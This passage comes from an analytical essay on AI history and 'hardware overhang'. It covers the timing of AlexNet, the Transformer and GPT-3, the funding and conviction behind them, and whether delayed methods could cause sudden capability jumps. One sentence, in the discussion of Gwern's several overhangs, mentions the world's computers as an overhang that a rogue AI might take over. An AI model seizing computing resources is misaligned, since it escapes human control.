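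Weak hardware does not explain the delay after 2008. A reader of Schmidhuber's 1991 work could have tried stacking fast-weight layers on a GPU in 2009, and the results could have shown the idea's worth. As far as anyone knows, nobody tried, and the people who would have cared about the idea were working on something else. Instead, the Transformer's inventors arrived at attention through the neural translator that Bahdanau and colleagues built in 2014.

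Mixture of experts took even longer to reach its main use. Sanderson and colleagues also trace it to 1991, and Barnett's catalogue lists DeepSeek's 2024 version, with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP of experiments. The hardware explanation is convincing here, because the design is worthwhile only when a network is already too expensive to use in full. It saves arithmetic by using only a small part of the network for each token, but the whole network still has to be held in memory, usually spread over many chips, and a program has to divide the work evenly among the parts.

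Byte-pair encoding began as a data compression method in 1994, and any computer of that time could run it. It became valuable for machine translation only when neural systems with fixed vocabularies kept failing on names. Residual connections and many other later inventions also solved problems that researchers met only once they had large models, so a researcher with 2012 hardware and no such model would have had little reason to look for them.

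### When several groups find the same thing

We can also learn what was missing by looking at who else was about to succeed. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. They argued that an invention becomes close to inevitable once its ingredients exist, regardless of who is alive at the time. If nobody finds an idea for decades and then several groups find it within a year or two, some condition they share has probably just changed.

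Uetz and Behnke, Strigl and colleagues, Krizhevsky, and Cireşan's team in Switzerland all wrote fast convolutional networks for GPUs between 2009 and 2011, soon after CUDA appeared. Convolutional networks were already twenty years old, so these versions almost certainly came when they did because graphics cards had become easier to program. Even a richer or more determined field would therefore have struggled to do the same in 2004.

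In the spring of 2017, a month before the Transformer, researchers at Facebook published a translation model built from convolutional layers, which also processed a whole sentence in parallel. Only Google's group thought of building the network out of attention. But both companies wanted to get rid of the LSTM's slow word-by-word reading at the same time, and both had large numbers of GPUs that LSTMs could not keep busy. The problem seems to have come from the newer machines, even though the solution would have run on much older ones.

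The inference requires the groups to be independent, but the three that built neural translators in 2013 and 2014 read one another's papers. Coincidences also happen by chance. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 people who each reach blindly for one of 1,000 apples. About 368 apples get one taker and 264 get two or more, so more than 40% of the apples that anyone touches are "multiple discoveries", even though conditions haven't changed. A count of coincidences is therefore poor evidence on its own. Price's model doesn't explain why several groups would make a discovery in the same two years, however, and that timing is the important evidence in the CUDA case.

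Even a real coincidence shows only that people could find the idea, not that they could use it. The Spanish work on neural translation in 1997, for example, had almost no successors until 2013. Hardware, software, public data and fashion also all changed around 2010, so we cannot tell from the timing which of them mattered.

### Two disclosures from 2026

In 2026 two leading companies published unusual details about how they train their models, which seem to suggest that methods still lag behind hardware. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these advanced the frontier of what AI can do. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's use of computing and that much of the recent improvement came from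 better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

MIT FutureTech puts the price of 10^26 FLOP on 2026 chips at about $105 million. If prices halve every two years, the same run would have cost about $300 million in 2023, which several companies could have paid. So a company with the full 2026 recipe could apparently have trained one of these models three years earlier.

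According to a forum post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes the later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. But a reply to that post notes that the word "most" means the largest and strongest models could have used more.

More importantly, the figure covers finished training runs but not the experiments that led to the recipe, and McCandlish himself calls computing an important foundation of AI research. A company can run thousands of small and medium-sized experiments and then need only a moderate run for the model it sells. AlexNet followed the same pattern, and its search took up to 70 times as much computing as the final run. Models trained with under 10^26 operations would then depend on large research computers, and in 2023 the hardware for the final run would have existed without the hardware for the search.

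The other disclosure, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own program code. The losses were measured after the first stage of training, when the models had only learned to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these numbers. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. This means the probability that the models typically gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. By the fitted lines, the loss fell further in the nine months after February than in the three years before.

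This could be read as a small overhang inside a single company. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this first stage of training for two years, while its chips improved and its researchers kept finding better methods. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its problems around March 2026, put two years of accumulated research into one model, and then used its spare computing capacity to make a few quick increases in size. gw does not claim to know this, only that any other explanation should have to be more convincing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees little difference at this stage between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He credits most of OpenAI's progress over that period to the later stages of training.

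The jump might also be partly an illusion. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Another worry is that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. An uncorrected change could hide progress early in the curve and make the recent drop look more exceptional than it was, but it would not create the drop unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

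If gw is right, the episode supports the overhang view in one respect, since both methods and machines sat unused for lack of a working way to combine them. It gives much less support to the idea that the methods could have been found without large computers. OpenAI's researchers had some of the biggest machines in the world throughout those two years, and the loss curve does not distinguish what they worked out by thinking from what they learned by running experiments.

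*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) proposes an experiment that could settle half of the question. Companies would train their newest methods with the previous year's amount of compute and compare the result with the previous year's methods. In an invented example, a 2026 model appears to be about three times as efficient as its predecessor, but is only 2.5 times as efficient at the predecessor's scale. Davidson thinks this difference is small over a single year, but it would be very large over the decades between the fast-weight networks and GPT-3.

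A large gain at the old scale would show that last year's machines could have run this year's methods, but not that anyone could have found the methods on those machines. To show that, a company would also have to publish how much compute its researchers used to develop the methods, including failed attempts. Barnett's catalogue lacks this figure.

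## Researchers' attention and institutions' willingness to spend

Eight gaming cards from 2011 could have run all the published experiments behind the Transformer, but nobody ran them for another six years. Most people had not thought of the design. A few groups, though, had a workable method, machines and data, and still acted late or not at all. Each is a kind of natural experiment, because one ingredient happened to be missing while the others were present. More conviction might have been enough for a group that lacked only that and did nothing, but something else held back any group that already had it.

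### Neural networks out of favour

By their own accounts, the researchers who believed in neural networks before 2012 were few and had trouble publishing. In Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning*, Yoshua Bengio recalls pressuring his students to work on neural networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They feared that reviewers would reject their papers, and reviewers quite often did. According to a joke of the time, putting "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chances at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS). Krizhevsky and colleagues report that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun at about the time of AlexNet, on the grounds that a neural network gives no insight into how to design a vision system.

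People on the other side remember it much the same way. A vision researcher interviewed in RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily* heard as a doctoral student that neural networks did not work and were best avoided, and so knew very little about them when AlexNet arrived.

Paper counts give a less dramatic picture. In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020) searched a database of abstracts for AI keywords. The share of papers on neural networks rose steeply in both countries during the 1990s, then shrank as other topics grew. But the American total was growing by about 11% a year, which nearly triples it in a decade, so the share could have fallen by almost two thirds in that time without any fall in the number of neural-network papers. The keywords came from recent conferences and a modern software manual, so the search probably missed some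 older work.

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, compared 106,278 publications on neural networks with 65,522 on symbolic AI, the older approach of programming explicit rules. Based on which publications other researchers cited, they find that neural networks were clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s, so researchers do not seem to have abandoned them. However, neither set of search terms includes support vector machines, a more mathematically elegant learning method that many researchers had moved to by 2008, so the comparison misses that neural networks were losing to a newer rival. Many of the neural network papers probably also came from engineers who used a small network as a ready-made tool and had no interest in improving it.

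In 2004, when hardly any other organisation would fund neural network research, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to give about $10 million over ten years to a programme led by Hinton that also included Bengio and LeCun. A million dollars a year is little for a whole field, but it would have bought 800 pairs of the graphics cards used to train AlexNet. Even if nearly all of it went on people and meetings, the programme could have afforded the hardware for an AlexNet.

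The CIFAR group had conviction and enough money, and the ImageNet pictures were available from 2009, but AlexNet still took three more years. This was partly because the researchers who believed in neural networks put much of their effort into unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled examples. This brought little success on the tests that vision researchers cared about. Hinton had believed in neural networks for decades, but he and his colleagues thought they lacked the right algorithms. *AI’s Scale* (MacKenzie, 2026) quotes him as saying that "it turned out it was mainly a question of scale".

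### The first years of ImageNet and CUDA

According to Understanding AI, a mentor told Fei-Fei Li in 2007, a few months into the ImageNet project, that she had taken the idea "way too far" and should grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. Many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many pictures. The conference that accepted her paper in 2009 gave it a poster, not a talk. Eleven teams entered the first ImageNet contest in 2010. Fewer entered the second, and the winner, a support vector machine, barely improved on the first year's result. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

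Nvidia had a similar experience with CUDA. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. By the end of 2008 the company's share price had fallen by 70%, though the financial crisis must explain much of that. Hinton told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, then asked the company for a free one, and it refused.

From 2009 to 2012, anyone with a few thousand dollars could have combined a public collection of pictures with a free programming system, but almost nobody did. This is the clearest overhang in this history.

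The sceptics had reasons for their doubts. LeCun and others had tried neural networks on larger and more complex pictures in the 1990s, with poor results. A reader of Understanding AI's article argues that the conventional wisdom was correct, because AlexNet's separate components did not work until somebody put them together. One prominent sceptic had told Hinton that he would need results on the real-world pictures that vision researchers themselves used, and Hinton took the advice. When the results came, sceptics tried the method on other tasks, such as finding each object within a picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues say the field switched over in the next year or two, which is probably faster than it would have if the sceptics had been merely prejudiced.

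The rejection of LeCun's paper is harder to excuse, because the reviewers' objection did not depend on how well his program performed. Fashion later seems to have worked against other methods too. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* complains that it became difficult to publish anything that did not involve neural networks.

Most of these memories come from people who turned out to be right, and the history tends to favor their side. Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* accuses LeCun, Bengio and Hinton of citing one another heavily in a 2015 survey while leaving out the field's earlier pioneers. Schmidhuber has his own claims to defend, but his group's DanNet was winning contests in 2011, which does not fit the story that a handful of outcasts in Canada kept the subject alive.

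Stories also get exaggerated in retelling. A French vision researcher, describing AlexNet's presentation in Florence to Cardon and colleagues, said that Hinton had locked Krizhevsky in a box until the program worked and that Krizhevsky was about 17, when he was actually a graduate student. People who spent the same years on an unpopular idea that never worked have seldom written memoirs, so we can't tell from these accounts how often a stubborn minority is right.

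### Google and the Meena chatbot

Google is the most obvious candidate to have built GPT-3 first. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, it designed its own chips, and it had been copying the web for two decades.

Google also spent heavily on at least one language model. In January 2020 it presented Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, which it had trained for 30 days on 2,048 cores of its TPU chips. If the cores ran at a third of their top speed, the training took about 10^23 FLOP, or a third of GPT-3's training compute. *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) must be wrong to put the gap between the two models at more than 4,000-fold. It also estimates that Meena took 14 times as much compute as GPT-2, which would mean that GPT-3 took 56,000 times as much as GPT-2. Dynomight's figure is about 300 times.

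So Google was willing to pay for a training run of nearly the right size. Because it wanted a better chatbot, it used the compute to train a network with 1/67 of GPT-3's parameters, making many passes through the same collection of conversations.

Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, drew a much bolder conclusion from the result. In an internal memo titled "MEENA Eats The World", he predicted that language models would enter people's lives in many ways and come to dominate the world's computing. Patel and Nishball report that Google's decision makers mostly ignored the memo or even laughed at it. Shazeer had the knowledge and the conviction, and he worked at a company with the means. But Meena came out only four months before the GPT-3 paper, so by then Google could hardly have been first even if its managers had fully agreed with him. The memo is also famous because it was right,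 and nobody has collected the memos from that year that made similar predictions about other technologies.

A better explanation for the years before Meena is how Google allocated its computers. David Luan, who worked at OpenAI and then at Google, described the system on the Latent Space podcast in 2024. Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, gave its researchers credits to buy time on chips, so anyone who wanted to do a very large training run had to persuade about 20 colleagues to give up their own work. OpenAI could concentrate its machines on one project. Luan was explaining how OpenAI had beaten a rival, but he knew both companies firsthand.

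*Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), by a researcher whom Google had recently laid off, describes a culture that fits this. Researchers largely chose their own subjects, and the writer's team worked on machine learning for smell. For some time, promotion depended on whether people outside the company recognised the importance of a researcher's work. The writer argues that this freedom produced the Transformer and the TPU, among other things, but that Google then failed to turn such discoveries into products. If so, the freedom that helped Google find the Transformer also made it harder for the company to invest heavily in it.

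### DeepMind's need for a target

Luan's explanation does not cover DeepMind, because it had a more top-down culture. In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, Jonathan Godwin, who used to work there, rules out a lack of ability or resources as the reason.

Godwin first points out that GPT-3 had no clear target. A Go program can be tested against the champion, and a predicted protein shape can be compared with a measured one. GPT-3 didn't "solve" a problem in this way, and nobody knew beforehand how much training it would take before the result counted as a success. DeepMind also judged itself by papers in elite journals and conferences, whose reviewers tend to dismiss a larger version of a known design as "just engineering". Comparatively few of GPT-3's authors had the usual academic record in machine learning. Godwin also thinks OpenAI was more willing to take a large risk in 2019 because many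 people saw it as unfocused and it had something to prove.

Institutions' reluctance to take risks is the weakest part of this explanation. In 2017, DeepMind used about half as much compute on AlphaGo Zero as GPT-3 later required, with no guarantee of success. The lack of an agreed goal explains more. A manager can defend an expensive failure if everybody agreed in advance on what would count as success, but there was no such agreement for a program that continues text.

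### Belief in scale at OpenAI

OpenAI had fewer resources than Google and no better ideas about network design, since it took the Transformer from Google's paper. In a remark that MacKenzie quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributes the company's success to its founders' belief that deep learning worked and improved with scale, and to their "religious" level of belief that the improvement would not stop.

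That view was unusual when OpenAI began. MacKenzie notes that from 2012 to about 2014, a typical research project used at most about eight graphics chips.

OpenAI then tested its belief. In January 2020 its researchers reported that their models' predictions of text improved smoothly as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute, with no sign of the trend levelling off. These "scaling laws" partly filled the gap that Godwin describes. A team could now forecast the loss of a model a hundred times larger, then train the model and check the forecast. But a lower loss was not valuable in itself, and researchers still had to take it on faith that it would lead to a useful program.

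Altman is recalling his own successful bet, but the order of events supports his account, because OpenAI was paying for larger models before it had the curves to justify them.

### Was money or conviction scarce?

Jones's figure of $5 million for GPT-3 is at the low end of later estimates. A best guess for the final training run is $12 million, with a likely range of $5 million to $33 million. With experiments and failed attempts included, the best guess is $49 million, with a range of $15 million to $130 million.

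| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| CIFAR's neural-network programme, ten years from 2004 | about $10 million |
| GPT-3, final training run | about $12 million |
| Google's purchase of Hinton's company after AlexNet | $44 million |
| GPT-3, including experiments | about $49 million |
| 2002 contract for two supercomputers, BlueGene/L and ASCI Purple | $290 million |
| Research and development at Google's parent company in 2019 | $26 billion |

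Money was clearly the obstacle for a university, but not for Google. GPT-3's final training run alone cost more than CIFAR had spent in a decade on the group that revived neural networks. The whole GPT-3 project would have taken about 0.2% of one year's research spending by Google's parent, Alphabet, and Google had paid almost as much as the project cost for a firm that consisted of Hinton and two students.

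But Google could not have funded every idea that looked as good as GPT-3 did in 2019. Fifty projects of that size would have cost about $2.5 billion, a tenth of its research budget. Conviction was scarce in the sense that somebody had to pick one of the 50, and a strong belief in computing power was not enough to pick the right one. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, admits to once being very interested in automated searches for better network designs as a way of turning compute into performance, but now regards them as a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model. Someone with money and a strong belief in compute might have funded those searches in 2017.

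### How soon others caught up

How quickly rivals copy a breakthrough is separate evidence of what had held them back. A rival that matches it soon after hearing of it must already have had the machines and most of the skills, and lacked only the knowledge of what to do or the belief that it was worth doing. A rival that tries at once but takes years was probably short of skill, data or money.

| Organisation | Model | Time after the GPT-3 paper |
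|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Gopher | 7 months |
| Google | PaLM | about 18 months |
| Meta | OPT-175B | 23 months |
| EleutherAI, an independent research collective | GPT-NeoX-20B | had not matched GPT-3 after 27 months |

The times for Gopher and PaLM are estimates of when the models existed, some months before their publication. At least 13 models of roughly GPT-3's class existed by September 2022, and the first after Gopher appeared in May 2021. Probably no university, very small company or government laboratory had produced one on its own. The closest was BLOOM, a collaboration led by the company Hugging Face. French state agencies gave the project more than $3 million for computing.

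Imitation was therefore quick for DeepMind and apparently slow or impossible for poor organisations, which is consistent with the comparison of budgets. The seven months DeepMind took fit Godwin's view that it could have built GPT-3 all along. But they are an imperfect measure of how quickly it could imitate GPT-3, because DeepMind seems to have already been interested in large language models when the GPT-3 paper appeared.

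Meta's model came 23 months after GPT-3, but a core team of 11 people built it in about 78 days, so for most of that time nobody at Meta was working on it. Waiting also made the job easier, because newer chips cut the cost of the final run to about $1.7 million and free programs for dividing a model among thousands of chips had become available. Meta may have had doubts or other priorities, or it may have sensibly waited for lower prices. We can't tell which from the model's date.

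The GPT-3 paper showed rivals that the approach worked, but it also described the model's size, its design and the sources of its training text. Their fast imitation shows that they had lacked either the knowledge that the approach worked or the technical details. To tell which, we would need a breakthrough that a company announced without explaining how it was done.

AlexNet's imitators took about as long as GPT-3's, although the hardware was thousands of times cheaper. Researchers spent some of that time learning to use the method. *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019) counts papers in fields near machine learning and finds that mentions of neural networks in abstracts rose steadily from 2012 to 2014. Diagrams of networks, which take effort to draw, became common only later, once researchers were using the method in their own work.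 In translation, Koehn blamed a shortage of GPUs and of people who could program them, so skill and equipment explain more of the two-year gap between the first success and the clear victories of 2016.

### When caution was reasonable

Reluctance may only have reflected the evidence, rather than being a separate obstacle as the argument so far assumes. Before 2012, large neural networks had not worked on photographs, and before 2020 nobody had seen a language model pick up new tasks well from a few examples. On this view, a manager who refused to pay for either was being careful with the institution's money. Only results were missing, and cheaper computing would eventually have produced them.

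The strength of this reply depends on how much an attempt would have cost. An attempt is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success is greater than the cost. For AlexNet, I assume a cost of $50,000, a guess that covers two graphics cards and a year of a student's time. If success was worth the $44 million that Google paid for the company, the attempt was worthwhile at any chance above about one in 900. Nobody in 2009 could have known that value, but even at a hundredth of it, a chance of one in nine would have been enough. For GPT-3, at $49 million, the same chance would have justified an attempt only if success was worth more than $440 million, so doubting GPT-3 was much more reasonable than ignoring ImageNet.

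Even so, a doubter could have paid for a smaller test. The version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters took 1/66 of the full model's compute, and would have cost less than $200,000 at the same price per unit of compute. OpenAI worked up through smaller models in this way, and other companies with the same published evidence could have done so too. They either interpreted the evidence differently or did not look for more.

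Experts also remained doubtful for a while after the results existed. Gwern recalls that people scoffed at the waste of training such a large model as GPT-3 for moderate gains on standard tests, and that the general reaction to the paper was disappointment. Half a year later, the paper had won a prize and people were saying the result had been obvious, but by then many of them had seen what the model could write. Gwern was an enthusiast from the start and may exaggerate the scoffing, but if the account is roughly right, the published test results were not enough to persuade people. In 2019, it was therefore hard to get evidence that might have convinced a committee without first building the model.

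### Gwern's inequality against the cases

Gwern's inequality implies that cheap computing and strong conviction should together have been enough for an attempt. AlexNet does not fit this well. By 2009 a suitable pair of graphics cards cost about $3,400, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had plenty of conviction and a million dollars a year between them, so the formula predicts an attempt that year. We can make it fit by counting only conviction about one particular experiment, training a large network on ImageNet. But the only sign of that conviction is that Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try it in 2011, and if we infer the conviction from the attempt, the formula would fit any date.

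Unwillingness to spend doesn't fully explain Google's case either, since the company trained its chatbot Meena with a third as much compute as GPT-3. It had more confidence in a chatbot than in a general model of text.

Luan's account suggests a testable version. Let P be the price of a project, n the number of researchers who support it and b the computing budget that each of them controls. The project goes ahead when P ≤ n × b. If a run needs the budgets of 20 researchers and only one supports it, that researcher must wait for the price to fall 20-fold, which takes almost nine years when prices halve every two years. If the laboratory's director supports it and controls the whole budget, the run can start at once. By this version, OpenAI could move first with fewer machines than Google because the people who allocated its machines believed in the project. A director who believed in automated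 design searches could have spent the same budget on them just as quickly.

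## What a delay would imply about sudden advances

A laboratory director who believes in a method can move the whole budget to it at once. If that budget has been growing for years while the method was missing, AI's abilities could jump suddenly. A past delay may therefore be a warning, since other methods could be missing today while the computers needed to run them accumulate.

### From a delay to a jump

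Suppose a method would work on the computers of a certain year, but nobody finds it. Computing keeps getting cheaper, and companies keep buying more of it for other kinds of AI. When somebody finally discovers the method, they can skip the small early models and start at the size the field has reached by then. If the available compute grows by a factor of g each year and the delay lasts d years, the unused compute, or slack, is

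slack = g^d.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a three-year delay leaves a slack of about 69-fold (4.1^3). Epoch AI's margin of error for the yearly growth is 3.7- to 4.6-fold, which gives a slack of 51- to 97-fold.

GPT-3 used roughly 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, so a factor of 69 is about three quarters of that step on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying compute by 69 would cut the avoidable part of a Transformer's loss by about a third, according to the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted.

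The 69-fold figure holds only if the discoverer can take over machines and money that already go to other AI projects. That was roughly true for GPT-3, since DeepMind had used half as much compute on a Go program in 2017. It was not true for AlexNet, because in 2009 there was no large vision project whose computers Krizhevsky could have borrowed. Two graphics cards bought in 2011 were only about 2.5 times as fast as two bought in 2008. On a fixed budget, with the price of compute halving every two years, a three-year delay leaves a slack of just 2.8.

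The length of a delay also doesn't determine how far performance jumps. Let the old method improve by r₁ a year, and let the best result that the new method could achieve improve by r₂ a year, whether or not anybody is using it. If people adopt the new method d years after it could have overtaken the old one, the record jumps by

(r₂ − r₁) × d,

which is (r₂ ÷ r₁ − 1) × d years of progress at the old pace. If the new method improves twice as fast as the old one, a three-year delay produces a three-year jump. If it improves ten times as fast, the same delay produces a jump of 27 years.

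*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives aeroplanes as an example. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. Planes became steadily faster over the next sixteen years, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When two pilots made the crossing in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the transatlantic speed record rose in one day even though the speed of planes had improved gradually.

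A jump can also happen without a delay. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic failed after about a month in 1858, and the next working one took eight years, mostly for lack of support. Either cable was a huge improvement on sending a short message by ship, and Grace thinks the timing made little difference to the size of the jump. Similarly, if a university had trained AlexNet as soon as the ImageNet pictures existed in 2009, it would have beaten the other programs by at least as much as it did in 2012, so we can't infer from its large margin that it was late.

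### How quickly people use the slack

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people use all the slack at once. After the Transformer appeared in June 2017, the compute used to train notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, while that of the largest AI models of all kinds grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2018. At those rates, language models gained about 12-fold on the largest models in three years. They caught up around mid-2020, when GPT-3 came out, though the date could be off by a year or more. The field therefore took about three years to use the slack, and OpenAI trained several smaller models along the way.

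Epoch AI also suggests, without much confidence, that AI as a whole had a compute overhang between 2010 and 2018. Experiments were small compared with the computing available, so researchers could enlarge them quickly by adding GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, researchers needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and experiments grew more slowly. If this is right, the field took about six years after AlexNet to use up the overhang.

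One reason for gradual progress is that the first version of a method is often poor. The 1858 transatlantic cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The first neural translator with attention also translated less well than a phrase-based system. A weak early version gives everybody some warning, and later versions deliver part of the delayed improvement before the method reaches full strength.

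This doesn't help if the method fails completely until one last piece is in place. Nuclear weapons came close to that, because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. Weight for weight, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Grace adds that people seem to have understood that nuclear weapons were possible only when they were already worth a huge effort, which is close to an overhang in Jones's sense.

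Large models also need settings and software that nobody can fully work out on small ones, as Google found when it added layers to its translator. A team that skips the middle sizes has to solve these problems during its most expensive run.

If AI crosses thresholds as it improves, using every new chip as it arrives would not prevent sudden changes. Human evolution is an example, since intelligence rose gradually from the level of a chimpanzee but probably still crossed a threshold. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses this example against a conclusion some people draw from the overhang argument. They conclude that companies should keep building the largest models they can, so that unused computing power never accumulates, which the piece calls a bad argument.

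### AlexNet and chess

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures sudden jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The investigation looks for discontinuities of more than ten years.

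AlexNet's jump of three to six years falls short of that. But the earlier trend consists of a single step, from an error of 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. AI Impacts uses 16.4% for AlexNet, the figure for networks trained only on the contest's pictures. The calculation for the raw error rate is then

(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ (28.2 − 25.8) ≈ 3.9 years of progress in one year,

or a discontinuity of about three years. If the winner of 2011 had done just one percentage point worse, the calculation with the reciprocal of the error rate would give almost twelve years instead of six, and AlexNet would have counted. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". The result is therefore hardly evidence that image recognition progressed smoothly.

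The chess data are much better. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. The most notable jump, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008, when the testers switched some programs to a faster computer and a strong new version of Rybka appeared. The ratings leave out special machines such as Deep Blue, and AI Impacts took them from Wikipedia without checking them.

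Chess programs improved smoothly despite a long delay. By Hippke's measurements, a modern program could have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer about ten years before real programs did. Progress was probably smooth because programmers found the better methods one small improvement at a time. A ten-year delay can produce a jump only if most of the missing knowledge is found at about the same time. Language models may be more prone to jumps than chess programs, since the Transformer alone accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

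### Jones's forecast

In July 2020, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that GPT-3 had revealed an overhang that still existed. He predicted that Google, Facebook and similar companies would start projects 100 times larger than GPT-3, "with timelines measured in months".

Jones's reasoning was mostly about money. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, so he found it entirely plausible that a company would spend a billion dollars on a model 100 times larger. He also calculated that gaming cards could in theory do for $25 the computing that cost $1,000 on the chips in the usual estimate for GPT-3, though he suspected that other bottlenecks made this unrealistic.

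He did list obstacles. GPT-3 needed about 500 chips for a year, and connecting 500,000 would be a very different problem. Those 500 chips were worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a project 100 times larger would have taken a whole quarter's supply. He thought engineers could overcome such limits, but perhaps not within months.

The table shows some of the largest models that followed. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except for PaLM's, which is 6 FLOP × 540 billion parameters × 780 billion training tokens.

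| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Months after the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 | 21 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | about 65 | 32 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | about 160 | 41 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | about 1,600 | 60 |

It took almost three and a half years for a model to use more than 100 times GPT-3's compute. At the usual growth of 4.1-fold a year, a 100-fold increase takes 3.3 years. The compute of the largest models therefore grew about as fast as one would have predicted without an overhang.

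If prices halve every two years, computing became about 3.3 times cheaper in those 41 months. The rest of Gemini Ultra's 160-fold increase, a factor of nearly 50, must have come from larger budgets, longer runs and better use of the chips. Jones was right that large companies could pay for much bigger models, but they took longer to do so than Jones expected.

Nine months after the forecast, he called his own post "shrill". He still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold increase within 18 months, but thought a 100-fold increase very unlikely in that time. He still believed in the overhang, but said that convincing people with large budgets was apparently much harder than he had thought. He had also assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 roughly as he did, but he was the only person he knew who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it.

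Gwern explains the slow response by distinguishing several overhangs. GPT-3 used up the overhang that an industrial computer science laboratory could exploit on a modest research budget. A much larger model was possible, but it needed a vastly larger budget, which Gwern puts at perhaps a tenth of the cost of one failed drug or a thousandth of the cost of a failed fusion reactor. Other overhangs come from the falling price of chips, from ways to compress a trained model to run on less hardware, and from the world's computers, which a rogue AI might take over. Gwern expects these to matter later, under different circumstances, and many of them are still growing.

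This explains Jones's mistake well. Slack at $5 million differs from slack at $1 billion because different people have to approve the spending. GPT-3 led rivals to spend similar amounts within a year or two, but not 100 times more.

Slack also accumulates only while hardware keeps improving. Gwern writes that delays caused by a weak economy or by individual decisions can be made up later because hardware improves in the meantime. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would be different because it would stop chip progress itself. Hard drive prices, for example, never returned to their earlier trend after floods in Thailand disrupted production.

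### Could a new method take over today's computers?

People still disagree about whether the next important method would spread as gradually as the Transformer did. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, thinks it would spread faster. He is answering people who believe human-level AI must be far away because language models will never reach it. The Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but Alexander says most of this time went into scaling up, which companies have now done. If somebody invents a new method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly give it an enormous amount of compute.

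He estimates the waiting time with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb in which the expected wait grows with the time that has already passed. One version gives the chance of a comparable discovery within t years as t ÷ (a + t), where a is the number of years since the last one. Nine years after the Transformer, the chance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. The method is very rough because it rests on a single interval.

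The history of GPT-3 supports only part of Alexander's argument. OpenAI had finished most of the scaling by 2020, but ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, after researchers had learned to train models with human feedback, which Alexander lists as a separate landmark discovery. A new method might also run poorly on existing machines. LSTMs could not keep large numbers of GPUs busy, and a new design that has to work step by step would have the same problem.

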